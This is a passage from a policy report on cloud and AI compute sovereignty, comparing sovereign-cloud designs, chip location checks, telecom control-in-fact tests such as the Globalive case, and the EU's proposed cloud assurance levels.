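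Cloud companies have responded to these worries with designs that they say would survive a withdrawal. One is AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon says in *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) that this cloud could continue operating "indefinitely" if cut off.

AWS has done substantial engineering to support the claim. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, AWS's ordinary regions all rely on a control plane in the United States, and some services, such as its identity service, run only there. The new cloud has its own identity, billing and account systems. According to AWS's *Design approach*, the new cloud also has name servers with European addresses and its own certificate authority, which removes the certificate problem described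 above. The European staff may use their copy of the source code only in exceptional cases.

The cloud still depends partly on Amazon's global operations. Global AWS teams develop the software, and some operational data, such as internal performance measurements, may leave the EU. The blog european.cloud argues that if the American parent withdrew, this cloud would be "starved" of updates and support but not shut down, because a German company controls the off switch. The point about updates and support is persuasive, but the point about the off switch is weaker, because the blog also found that the German company is a wholly owned Amazon subsidiary. It is a GmbH, a type of company whose shareholders can instruct and dismiss its managing directors. The directors could refuse an illegal instruction, but Amazon could replace them.

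There is little independent evidence on the most important question, whether the cloud can run without any connection to the United States. At the launch, Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said this still had to be tested, according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*. Outside auditors have since reported on 69 of the cloud's services, but AWS describes their reports as Type 1, which means they assess whether suitable controls were designed and put in place, and not whether the controls worked over a period of months, as a Type 2 report would.

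AWS then scheduled its own test for 24 October 2026. For several hours, staff in the EU would disconnect the cloud from AWS's global network, send its traffic through European internet providers, and shut the gateway that brings in source code and software updates (Becker 2026, in *AWS*). Such a test can expose a hidden dependence on a computer in Virginia, but a few hours cover only the first column of State N's table. To test "indefinitely", AWS would have to leave the gateway shut for months and let the European staff fix security holes from their copy of the source code.

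In its voluntary criteria for cloud autonomy, published in April 2026, the BSI asks providers to test disconnection every year, according to ZeroServices' *Digital Sovereignty*. The agency is well placed to judge the results, but it is not a complete outsider because it has a cooperation agreement with AWS.

### Foreign technology, local operator

A second design puts a domestic company in charge of foreign software. In France, S3NS, controlled by the defence and electronics group Thales, runs Google's cloud technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. China's telecom rules have required a similar arrangement for years, and a local company, 21Vianet, runs Microsoft's cloud there.

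The makers' main claim is that French staff are in charge. These staff hold the logins, run the control plane and decide which updates to install. S3NS quarantines and checks Google's updates before installing them. The French servers would therefore keep running if Google or Microsoft refused to deal with France tomorrow, and no foreign parent could replace the directors. This is a real advantage over the Brandenburg cloud.

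It is less clear how long they would last. Microsoft publishes security fixes every month, so the first gap would appear within weeks and then grow. In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland and give its European partners the right to use it if necessary. That would help Bleu only if its engineers could maintain software that thousands of people at Microsoft wrote.

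France's cybersecurity agency certified S3NS in December 2025 after checking its security and its protection from foreign law. More direct evidence may come from Germany, where the BSI is testing a version of Microsoft's cloud that runs outside Microsoft. It runs on the infrastructure of Delos, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. heise online's *Digital dependency* reports that the BSI expects results by the end of 2026.

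### Systems built to run disconnected

A third design needs no outside connection. The supplier delivers a small cloud with its own control plane, and the customer's staff run it in a closed room. Google says its version never needs to contact Google. Azure Local, Microsoft's ordinary product for customers' own buildings, must contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but staff can't create new ones. Microsoft therefore developed a disconnected version. Frontier's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) reports that Microsoft expanded the range in October 2026 with local AI and encryption keys that the customer holds. It also notes that having operational control is not the same as being independent of the supplier.

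The customer can check this design more easily than the others, because it can leave the cable unplugged. AWS has run isolated clouds for American intelligence agencies since 2014, which is good evidence that the technology can work for years without an outside connection. But AWS was willing to help throughout, and its staff kept bringing in updates and new hardware, so the record is weak evidence that a cloud could keep running if its supplier turned hostile.

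A disconnected system also has drawbacks. Staff have to bring in every update on a disk or through a one-way link, the system offers fewer services, and idle chips can't earn money from outside customers. These drawbacks are probably worth accepting for a defence ministry, but not for a government that also promised growth and cheap computing for start-ups.

### Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court

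Two interruptions in 2025 involved a much simpler use of power than shutting down a data centre. In both, somebody closed accounts.

Nayara Energy, the Indian oil refiner, lost its Microsoft services on 22 July 2025, four days after the EU sanctioned it. Nayara said Microsoft had acted without notice, based on its own reading of European rules that didn't apply in India, and had locked the company out of its own data even though its licences were fully paid. Microsoft said little publicly except that it was in talks with the EU about keeping the service going. The service was back by 30 July.

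When Microsoft withdrew its service, Nayara's email failed at once, and the company moved to an Indian provider, Rediff, within days. The old messages and files were harder to replace because only Microsoft could restore access to them. An off-site copy would have mostly solved this problem at little cost.

The case of the International Criminal Court is less clear. The United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

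Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single person's account and the other the whole court. Microsoft's wording leaves open who closed the account. The court's own administrators could have done it, perhaps after Microsoft warned that the whole service was at risk, or Microsoft could have done it directly. In the first case, the court would have kept formal power over its users but used it under pressure. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

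The location of the servers made no difference in either case. A local data centre would have helped Nayara only if Nayara or a willing Indian company had also run the identity service.

### Could a chip maker switch off its chips?

Chips cut off from external networks would seem to be safe from outside control, unless the manufacturer could disable them. In May 2025 the US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which aims to catch smuggling to China by requiring advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported.

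Location checks can work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. At the speed of light in optical fibre, a chip whose answer arrives after 10 milliseconds can be at most

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore faster than a signal could travel to Shenzhen and back, a distance of about 2,600 kilometres each way, the chip isn't in Shenzhen. This method can't give the chip's exact location, and a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since a congested network also causes delay.

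Cotton's bill dealt with verifying a chip's location and didn't require an off switch. Other proposals go further. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation described offline licensing, under which a chip would stop after a set amount of use unless it received a renewal signed by the manufacturer. This would work even without a network connection, because nobody would need to send the chip a command to stop it.

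On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The regulator asked for an explanation and documents about possible "backdoors", citing the American proposals for tracking and claims that remote shutdown was already feasible. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. In a blog post a few days later, it argued that kill switches would help hackers, who would need to find only one flaw to disable many machines.

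The regulator produced no evidence of a backdoor, and it had other motives for discouraging purchases, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia had an equally obvious motive to deny the claim, but its argument about hackers is a good one, and a secret kill switch would ruin its foreign sales if anyone found it. An existing kill switch therefore seems unlikely. The stronger reason for concern is that Nvidia signs the firmware, so it could add a restriction later, by choice or because a law required it. A state could refuse that update and go without the security fixes that came with it, but it couldn't refuse firmware already installed on new chips.

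Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. That December, Nvidia announced optional software that reports where a customer's chips are, and said that it couldn't control them. The remote access rules that Washington issued in November 2026 instead address foreigners' use of American chips over a network. A cloud company can presumably enforce them with ordinary account controls, without new chip features.

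For State N, the important detail in any future location rule is what happens when a chip doesn't respond to a location check. If the exporter only sends a letter, a disconnected data centre can keep running. If the chips need regular contact with an outside system to work, disconnecting the data centre would shut them down.

### Why control comes in degrees

Cruzes describes sovereignty as a spectrum that depends on which layers a country controls and which dependencies it accepts. For operational control, the seven powers make it possible to say more exactly where an arrangement falls:

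| Power | State N as it opened | AWS in Brandenburg | S3NS and Bleu | Disconnected system with state staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manage users, machines and logs | Foreign operator | Amazon's German subsidiary | French company | The state |
| Install or refuse updates | Foreign operator | Amazon's German subsidiary | French company | The state |
| Write updates | Foreign companies | Mostly AWS's global teams | Google or Microsoft | Foreign supplier |
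| Supply replacement chips | Foreign manufacturer | Amazon and other foreign manufacturers | Foreign manufacturer | Foreign manufacturer |

Control increases from left to right in the first two rows and hardly changes in the last two. A state can train and hire people to run a data centre within a few years. Writing the software takes much longer, and almost no country can make the chips. So in practice, more control gives a state time, and how much time it needs depends on the dispute. Nayara would have needed about a week. Nexperia's Chinese arm needed almost a year to replace its wafers, even though they came from a competitive market.

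The degree of control also varies between services in the same building. If State N's own staff ran the machines and kept an open-weight model on them, the tax office could probably keep using it for years after every foreign supplier left. Clerks who relied on hosted access to the foreign frontier model would lose it as soon as the developer closed their accounts.

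## Telecom ownership limits and the test of control in fact

Long before AI data centres existed, governments tried to keep essential networks out of foreign hands, usually by capping the shares that foreigners could hold in telephone and radio companies. Regulators then found that some companies met the cap while an outside backer made the decisions, so they introduced tests of control in fact, which look at who actually directs a business.

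### Why states capped foreign ownership

American limits on foreign ownership grew out of a concern that, in a war, a foreign-owned radio station on American soil could send messages to enemy ships. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and telephone companies, traces its limits to House committee hearings in March 1912. In 1915 the Navy took over a station at Sayville, on Long Island, because it suspected the German-owned operator of sending such messages. In 1919 General Electric bought out the British-controlled American Marconi company and turned it into the Radio Corporation of America, whose charter limited foreigners to a fifth of the stock.

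Governments later added peacetime reasons. The FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (2026) lists national security, law enforcement and trade policy. Law enforcement is included partly because phone companies carry out wiretaps, so their staff know whom the police are listening to. Canada's reasons were more economic. In *Globalive Wireless Management Corp. v. Public Mobile Inc* (2011), the Federal Court of Appeal explained that Parliament expected Canadian-controlled companies to be more willing to invest in the country's networks and serve rural customers.

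### The American limits and the six questions

Section 310(b) of the Communications Act of 1934 limits foreign ownership to 20% of a company that itself holds a broadcast or common carrier licence (a common carrier sells transmission to the public, as a mobile operator does). The limit is 25% for foreigners who invest through an American parent company, but the FCC can allow up to 100% unless it finds that this would harm the public interest. In 2001 it let Deutsche Telekom buy all of VoiceStream, now T-Mobile US, although the German state was still Deutsche Telekom's largest shareholder. For a mobile operator, the 25% limit therefore works much like foreign-investment screening.

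A cap on shares does nothing about an owner who keeps the shares and hands over the business. Section 310(d) therefore bars a licensee from transferring control of its licence without the FCC's approval, and in a 1963 case called Intermountain Microwave the agency settled on six questions for detecting a hidden transfer:

1. Does the licensee have unrestricted use of all the station's facilities and equipment?
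2. Does it control daily operations?
3. Does it make and carry out the policy decisions, including applications to the FCC?
4. Does it hire, supervise and dismiss the staff?
5. Does it pay the bills?
6. Does it receive the money and profits?

The questions apply to American outsiders as well as foreign ones. In 1992 the FCC decided a dispute over La Star, which had applied for a mobile phone licence near New Orleans. A small local company held 51% of La Star, but the agency found that the partner with 49% controlled it.

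By 2003 the FCC thought the six questions were making it hard for many licensees to rent out unused spectrum (radio frequencies) to companies that wanted to build their own equipment. Such a tenant would run the station, employ the staff and keep the profits, so the licensee would fail nearly every question and need approval for the lease. The FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003) replaced the questions, for leases only, with two conditions. The licensee must make sure that the tenant follows the rules, which includes keeping the right to inspect its operations and end the lease, and must handle all dealings with the FCC about the spectrum. A licensee that meets both conditions only has to notify the agency. A licensee that wants to hand over control for the length of the lease can still do so with quick approval, and the tenant then answers to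 the FCC directly.

The change moved the test from running the equipment to supervising whoever runs it. The FCC could accept this because a company that misuses leased spectrum is easy to replace, since another company can use the same frequencies. The FCC also applied the foreign-ownership rules to companies leasing spectrum, so a foreign company couldn't lease what it wasn't allowed to own.

Its latest rules, in force since May 2026, distinguish influence from control. If a foreign investor has the right to take part in running a partnership, the agency may count that investor as holding all the partnership's votes, however small the stake. But according to the Federal Register, the agency uses this figure only to determine which investors need approval, and it assesses separately whether an investor can actually make the decisions.

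### Team Telecom and its security agreements

When a foreign investor applies to exceed the 25% limit, or a foreign-owned company asks to carry international calls, the FCC usually sends the application to Team Telecom, a group of officials from the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments. The group worked informally until April 2020, when an executive order put the attorney general in charge and gave the group 120 days for a first review and 90 more for a second. It can recommend approval, refusal, or approval only if the company signs a security agreement.

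The best-known agreement dates from 2003, when Global Crossing, a bankrupt company whose cables linked 27 countries, was selling 61.5% of itself to Singapore Technologies Telemedia, which belonged to the Singaporean state. According to a 2013 Washington Post account, Global Crossing had to keep a network operations centre on American soil and let US officials visit it at 30 minutes' notice. American citizens screened by the US government handled all surveillance requests and often could not tell the company's own directors about them. The agreement became a model for later ones.

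These terms governed access to the network and gave the American government considerable operational control without owning shares, but they depended on the company's honesty. China Telecom's American subsidiary gave similar written assurances in 2007. In 2020 the Justice Department accused it of, among other things, making inaccurate statements about where it stored its American records. The FCC withdrew its authorisation the following year and gave it 60 days to stop its services. The government could do this with little disruption because American customers had plenty of other carriers.

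### Globalive: Canadian votes, Egyptian money

Canada has had the most thorough public argument about control in fact. In 2008 a new company, Globalive, bid 442.1 million Canadian dollars for 30 mobile licences covering about 23 million people. Its founder, Anthony Lacavera, was Canadian, and Orascom, an Egyptian telecom group that Naguib Sawiris controlled, was an investor.

Canadian law set three conditions for a phone company. Canadians had to make up at least 80% of the board, they had to own at least 80% of the voting shares, and foreigners could not control the company in any other way. But the regulations treated a holding company as Canadian if Canadians held two thirds of its votes. Lacavera's company, AAL, held 66.68% of the votes in a holding company, clearing the threshold by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and Orascom held 32.02%. At first there was also a second holding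 company in the chain between that one and Globalive, and Orascom held a third of its votes directly. Multiplying through the chain, Orascom's share of the votes was

0.333 + (0.667 × 0.320) = 0.333 + 0.213 = 0.547

So Orascom had about 55% of the votes when traced through the chain, and Globalive still counted as entirely Canadian-owned.

The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), held public hearings in September and October 2009. Globalive rewrote its agreements several times during them. It abolished the second holding company, removed some of Orascom's powers over the sale of the business and deleted the loan conditions that let Orascom restrict Globalive's spending. The CRTC accepted that the company now met the rules on shares and board membership, and then considered the test of control in fact.

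For this it borrowed a test from a 1993 airline case. Control in fact is "the ongoing power or ability, whether exercised or not" to decide a company's strategy, and it can also mean the ability to run the company from day to day. Influence amounts to control only when it is "dominant or determining", but several weak influences may add up to a dominant one. CRTC (2009) went through Orascom's influences one by one:

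| Source of influence | Terms after Globalive's changes | The regulator's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board | AAL and Orascom each choose 4 of 11 directors; 3 are independent | AAL should choose 6 and Orascom 5 |
| Vetoes | Orascom can block various large decisions, with money thresholds of $22.1 million | The threshold should be 5% of the whole company's value |
| Sale of shares | AAL has a guaranteed minimum price if it leaves within a set period | A minority owner normally gets this protection, so it hints at who is in charge |
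| Technical services | Orascom advises on network design, suppliers and new products, and passes on its bulk discounts | Lasting influence, because Globalive needs the benefits |
| Brand | Globalive trades as WIND, a name that belongs to an Orascom affiliate | Some influence |
| Equity | Orascom has 65.1% of all shares, mostly without votes | Some influence, but in line with earlier approvals |
| Debt | Orascom has supplied $508.4 million, about 99% of the total | Unacceptable, given the equity |

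Globalive could cancel the technical agreement at any time, but in some circumstances it would owe Orascom 100 million dollars, less the fees it had already paid. Globalive had more than 200 Canadian employees with their own telecom expertise, and it argued that the discounts were the main purpose of the agreement. The regulator replied that the discounts were the reason Globalive would keep the agreement.

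The regulator said that if Globalive made the remaining changes, Orascom's equity, technical help and brand together would not have amounted to control, but the debt decided the case. Orascom had lent the full price of the licences, 442.4 million dollars, and committed another 66 million for running costs. Interest started at 12 percentage points above the bank rate and would rise to 18. In an earlier case, the regulator had accepted a foreign investor with 65% of the equity only after it cut its share of the debt to below 20%. Globalive still needed several hundred million dollars to finish its network, and banks weren't lending because the financial crisis had begun just after the auction.

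Globalive argued that a loan gives the lender influence only if the lender has powers it can use. Orascom could no longer call the loans in early or forbid spending, and Globalive could put off repayment until 2014. The regulator nevertheless held on 29 October 2009 that it "cannot conclude that Globalive is not controlled in fact" by a foreigner, and went on to find that Globalive was. The evidence in the decision supports the first, weaker finding better than the second.

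### The cabinet, the courts and what happened next

The federal cabinet overruled the regulator on 10 December 2009. It used the same test and agreed that separate influences can together amount to control, but it judged the loans by their terms. Orascom had given up most of a lender's usual protections and could not convert the debt into shares, while Globalive could repay early without penalty. The cabinet also expected Globalive to find other lenders. It concluded that Globalive was Canadian-controlled and added that keeping the company out would deprive Canadians of competition. Globalive launched six days later.

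Public Mobile, a smaller rival, challenged the cabinet's order in court, and the Federal Court quashed it in February 2011. Mondaq's *Federal Court Decision Signals Continued Uncertainty Surrounding Foreign Ownership and Control* reports that Globalive had about 250,000 subscribers by then. The judge objected that the cabinet had read the law as encouraging foreign capital, an aim the statute doesn't mention, and had tried to limit its ruling to one company.

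The Federal Court of Appeal restored the order in June. It found that the cabinet had first settled control on the facts, and had considered policy only when deciding whether to overrule the regulator. It added that the cabinet could have considered policy earlier, because the cabinet need not assess control "only as a corporate lawyer would". The court was reviewing whether the cabinet's view was reasonable, so its judgment doesn't mean that the regulator was wrong. According to Lexpert, a Canadian legal magazine, the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

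In June 2012 Parliament exempted carriers with less than 10% of Canada's telecom revenue from the ownership rules. A carrier stays exempt if it outgrows the threshold without buying other carriers. The three big operators remain subject to the rules. However, foreign buyers still had to pass investment screening. In October 2013 the government cited national security when it blocked an investment firm co-founded by Sawiris from buying Allstream, which ran a national fibre network.

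Later events supported the regulator's view more than the courts did. VimpelCom, an Amsterdam-based group with Russian and Norwegian shareholders, took over Orascom's parent in 2011. In January 2014, just before an auction of valuable new frequencies, it refused to fund a bid, and Globalive's mobile business had to withdraw. Few decisions are more strategic for a young phone company than whether to buy spectrum, and the foreign backer made this one without calling in a loan or casting a vote. The cabinet had looked carefully at the existing loans, but VimpelCom's power came from its ability to refuse new funding.

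### China: foreign software, licensed locally

Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook* explains that a company needs a telecom permit to sell cloud services in mainland China, and that only locally registered companies with less than 50% foreign investment can apply. 21Vianet therefore runs Microsoft's Azure cloud there through a subsidiary. The two companies began working together in 2014. Caixin Global's *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership* (2018) adds that a 2017 policy made a Chinese operator compulsory for cloud services.

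Amazon has the same arrangement with two companies, Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia. In late 2017 Sinnet agreed to buy the Beijing cloud's physical equipment for up to two billion yuan. Customers sign contracts with the Chinese firms, and Data Center Knowledge's *AWS Announces New China Region, but AWS Isn’t the Provider* notes that both clouds are isolated from Amazon's global network. Since 2024 a pilot scheme has let wholly foreign-owned companies apply for data-centre licences in a few places, including Beijing and Shanghai. But AWS's *Amazon Services by Region*, updated in February 2026, still lists Sinnet and NWCD as the operators.

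This gives China most of what the six questions cover. Chinese staff run the machines, Chinese companies bill the customers, and an account from Amazon's global cloud doesn't work there. A court in Seattle could order Amazon to close an account in Beijing, but Sinnet would have to close it. The American companies could still stop licensing and updating their software, which would harm the Chinese services over months, as it would the French clouds that run on Google's and Microsoft's technology.

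China gets fewer services in return. *The Complete Guide to AWS China*, from AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies sell software there, counts about 122 Amazon services in China in October 2026, compared with 395 worldwide. The missing services include Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers elsewhere access to frontier models.

The evidence on Microsoft is less clear. When OpenAI closed its own service to China in 2024, TechRadar's *OpenAI may not be available in China* reported that the cloud run with 21Vianet still offered OpenAI's models. More recent reports describe a different route. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in June 2026 that Chinese customers connect over the internet to a Microsoft data centre in Singapore, mostly to support their business abroad. Constantin (2026), in *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer*, put ByteDance on course to spend a billion dollars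 a year with Microsoft, mainly on OpenAI's models, and The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported talks in November about adding roughly half that amount. OpenAI and Google also confirmed supplying the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*.

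Large Chinese companies have therefore gained access to American frontier models hosted outside China, with the locally operated clouds playing little or no role. This access depends on Microsoft's choice to be less strict than OpenAI, which OpenAI resents, and American lawmakers have asked Microsoft to explain the ByteDance talks, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026).

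Local operation may even deter developers, because the more control the host state's company has, the more they have to trust it. To serve a frontier model from Sinnet's machines, a developer would have to put the model's weights on servers controlled by Sinnet's staff, who might be able to copy them.

### The six questions in State N

Suppose State N copies the Canadian rule and licenses only data-centre operators that are at least 80% locally owned. Its fund sets up a company, N Cloud, and puts the building and chips into it. The fund keeps 80% of the shares and the foreign cloud company takes the other 20%. N Cloud gets the licence, then signs the fifteen-year operating contract described earlier.

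| Question | Answer for N Cloud |
| --- | --- |
| Unrestricted use of the facilities? | No. N Cloud owns the chips, but the cloud company's scheduler decides who gets them. |
| Control of daily operations? | No. The cloud company runs the control plane. |
| Policy decisions? | Mostly no. N Cloud files the licence papers, while the cloud company chooses the customers, the software and the date for new chips. |
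| Staff? | Mostly no. N Cloud employs the guards and electricians, and the engineers work for the cloud company. |
| Paying the bills? | Partly. N Cloud paid for the building and chips, and the cloud company pays the wages and the electricity. |
| Money and profits? | Mostly no. N Cloud gets its rent, and the cloud company keeps everything else that users pay. |

An FCC official using the 1963 questions would conclude that N Cloud had handed its licence to the cloud company. A Canadian official would probably agree, with a different emphasis. N Cloud is better off than Globalive was in that it owes the foreign company no money, but it depends much more on that company's technology, because Globalive had people who could have run a phone network without Orascom's advice.

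N Cloud could easily pass the looser test that the FCC applies to leases. It would need to add a right to inspect the site and end the contract for breaches, and to deal with the regulator itself, but no engineers would have to change employer. That might be enough for a state that mainly wants someone local to fine when things go wrong, but it would be a poor test for a state that fears the operator's sudden withdrawal, because a right to dismiss the operator is of little use when nobody else in the country can do the job.

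N Cloud could change every answer to yes by hiring its own engineers, licensing the control software as 21Vianet does, and charging users directly. Several companies have done this.

### Where the comparison with phone networks fails

Even then, State N would be less secure than a country whose phone company had passed the same test. Once built, a phone network can provide service without its foreign backer. If Orascom had walked away from Canada, callers in Toronto could still have phoned Calgary as long as the network was powered and in working order. Users of N Cloud mostly want the foreign frontier model, and its developer supplies each answer on request. Even if the answer to all six questions were yes for N Cloud, the developer could still close the ministries' accounts.

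Phone networks aren't fully independent either. In December 2018 a certificate expired in software from Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker, and up to 32 million customers of the British operator O2 lost mobile data for about a day. But operators can usually repair such faults, and old equipment goes on working. Small American carriers were still running Huawei equipment years after the FCC declared the company a security threat and told them to replace it. Those networks carried calls much as before, while an AI model that stops improving can fall well behind its rivals within a year.

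Telecom regulators also had bargaining power, because nobody can run a mobile network in a country without its frequencies. In exchange for a licence, the state could demand local directors, local staff and a control room on its own soil. China could bargain similarly over its cloud market because it was very large. A model developer needs no frequencies to serve State N from abroad, and may earn very little there. State N could threaten to withhold a licence, but doing so would cut off its own users.

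## How European rules grade the sovereignty of cloud services

Governments can refuse to buy from cloud providers that fail a test, a milder power than a telecom regulator's ability to enforce its conditions by withholding a licence. France turned such a test into a certificate, and the European Commission has proposed a graded version for the whole European Union.

### France's SecNumCloud

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants the SecNumCloud qualification to individual cloud services. Its *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) contains version 3.2 of the requirements, which ANSSI (2025) still applied in a qualification decision. Most of the requirements concern ordinary security, such as backups and yearly audits, but the last chapter covers all four notions of sovereignty.

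The location rules require the provider to keep customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there, though help-desk staff may work elsewhere under supervision. The jurisdiction rules require its registered office, head office and main establishment to be in the EU.

Under the ownership rule, no single company from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the provider's capital or votes, and all such companies together may not hold more than 39%. Neither a contract nor the provider's articles may give them a veto or the right to appoint most of the board. But foreign holders with 39% could still block changes to the articles of a French public limited company by voting together, because such changes need two thirds of the votes cast. The ban on vetoes doesn't prevent this, since it covers only vetoes granted in a contract or the articles.

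The rules on operational control require that a foreign supplier have no technical means of accessing customers' data. The provider must also be able to keep the service going with its own staff or by turning to at least two other companies. This is close to a withdrawal test, but it doesn't specify how long the service must last. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* explains that S3NS passed although it runs on Google's software.

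### The Commission's proposal

Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a law firm's commentary, describes the EU proposal as an attempt to scale up ideas that SecNumCloud tested. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published on 3 June, justifies the proposal by noting that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold over 70%.

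The draft creates four "Union assurance levels". Within a year of the law taking effect, each member state would have to list the public activities that matter for public order, such as defence and policing, and assign each one to level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it thought inappropriate. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. A body that had to change provider would have up to twelve months to do so.

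Providers certify themselves for level 1. For the higher levels they pay an independent auditor, who reviews the service again every year. A national authority then decides, and the other member states have 60 days to object.

The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, have equal powers and must both agree, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. On 18 November the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still classed it as legislation in progress. If both institutions agreed by the end of 2027, governments would have until late 2028 to finish their lists, and some public bodies would not have to move before late 2029.

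### What each level requires

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for each sovereignty level. To qualify for a level, a service has to meet that level's requirements and those of every lower level.

| Requirement | Notion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider established in the EU | Jurisdiction | Yes | Yes, with subcontractors | Same | Same |
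| Machines in the EU | Location | Yes, unless the customer asks otherwise | Yes, and staff too | Same | Same |
| Customer data in the EU | Location | Yes, unless the customer asks otherwise | Same | Same | No exception for sensitive data |
| Technical support | Location, operational control | May come from abroad, with safeguards | Only from the EU | Only by EU residents and firms free of foreign control | Same |
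| EU citizenship of staff | Jurisdiction | No rule | Available on request | Compulsory | Same |
| Foreign control of the provider | Ownership | Allowed | Allowed, with proof of safeguards | Barred, except from approved countries | Barred |
| Foreign sanctions | Jurisdiction | No rule | Foreign-controlled providers must be shielded from them | Same, for approved countries | Does not arise |
| Foreign subsidiaries | Jurisdiction | No rule | Kept separate | Same | Same |
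| Home-state law on software flaws | Jurisdiction | No duty to report flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them | Same | Same | Same |
| Subcontractors | Operational control | Disclosed and supervised | Same | Same | Same |
| List of software components | Operational control | No rule | Yes | Same | Same |
| Foreign software | Operational control | No rule | Remote interference blocked, key code audited, exit plan | Same | No effective foreign control over its development |
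| Open-source software | Operational control | No rule | Remote interference blocked | Same | Same |
| Training foreign AI on the data | None of the four | No rule | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Cybersecurity | None of the four | State of the art | "Substantial" certificate | Same | "High" certificate |

Level 1 is mostly about location and jurisdiction, and an American company with a European subsidiary could probably meet it. The rule on software flaws will exclude some other providers. It is obviously aimed at Chinese-controlled ones, because China has required companies to report newly found flaws to its government since 2021.

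Level 2 admits foreign-controlled providers only if they show that their owner cannot access customer data, disrupt the service or make them obey foreign sanctions, embargoes and similar measures that EU or national law does not recognise. Export controls would presumably count as similar measures. Auditors should look for evidence that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for data or disruption.

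Amazon's Brandenburg cloud shows how demanding this requirement is. Amazon can replace the German directors, and its global teams write the updates, so the auditor would have to decide whether staff and contracts make it impossible to obey a foreign request. Providers must also tell the public body about each foreign request and confirm that they refused it, which a secret American order may forbid.

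From level 3, whether a provider qualifies usually depends on its owner's nationality. The draft uses the EU defence fund's definition of control, which is based on decisive influence, instead of percentage caps like the French ones. Auditors trace every holder of 5% or more and examine vetoes, board appointments, long supply contracts and loans that make the provider dependent on someone. An auditor using this list would have questioned Orascom's loans to Globalive, as the Canadian regulator did.

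The exception at level 3 is for countries that the Commission approves. Such a country must have an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, and it must have no power to make a provider disrupt service or apply sanctions that EU law does not recognise. It must also not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology, and must open its own cloud market and public contracts to European companies. (The annex cites article 19 for this power, which is actually in article 18.)

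The United States could hardly qualify with its present sanctions and export controls. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which are probably the sort of partners it has in mind. But British sanctions laws also bind British companies abroad, so even a close ally might fail if the Commission read the conditions strictly.

Level 4 removes the exception and extends the test from the provider to its software. No foreign company or state may have effective control over the design, development or maintenance of the components. Effective control includes the ability to influence which security holes get fixed and whether the product continues. A European company running licensed Google or Microsoft software might reach level 3 but would fail level 4. Level 3 is possible because the annexes expressly allow for joint ventures with foreign firms.

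### Arguments over the levels

The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that several European stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

One objection to grading ownership is that shareholders' nationality is only a rough guide to the risks public bodies fear, which are that somebody will take their data or stop their service. Those risks depend on which laws reach the provider and how its engineers have built the system. A provider can also reduce them without a change of owner, for example by leaving the encryption keys with the customer. If this is right, auditors should grade the safeguards and ignore who owns the provider.

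The Commission can answer that level 2 does grade safeguards, and that it expects most public services not to need the highest levels. Approving countries one by one also lets the Commission treat a Swiss owner differently from a Chinese one. It also argues that the "sovereign" versions foreign providers sell are still exposed to foreign law and the risk of disruption. This argument holds up for subsidiaries like Amazon's German one.

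The ownership test is weaker for European-owned companies, because they are not immune to foreign pressure. In November 2018 SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, cut off several Iranian banks after the United States restored its sanctions. EU law forbade European companies to comply with those sanctions. The draft's duty to resist foreign sanctions applies only to foreign-controlled providers, so a European cloud company could close a sanctioned customer's account without failing that criterion.

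Another complaint is that the top levels confuse sovereignty with isolation. If sovereignty means being able to choose and manage one's dependencies, a state gains little by giving up good foreign software. Programmers in many countries write cloud software together, and a purely European version would probably have fewer features and slower security fixes. The locally run American clouds in China offer less than a third of Amazon's usual services, which suggests that separation can reduce what a cloud provides, although Chinese regulation accounts for some of that gap.

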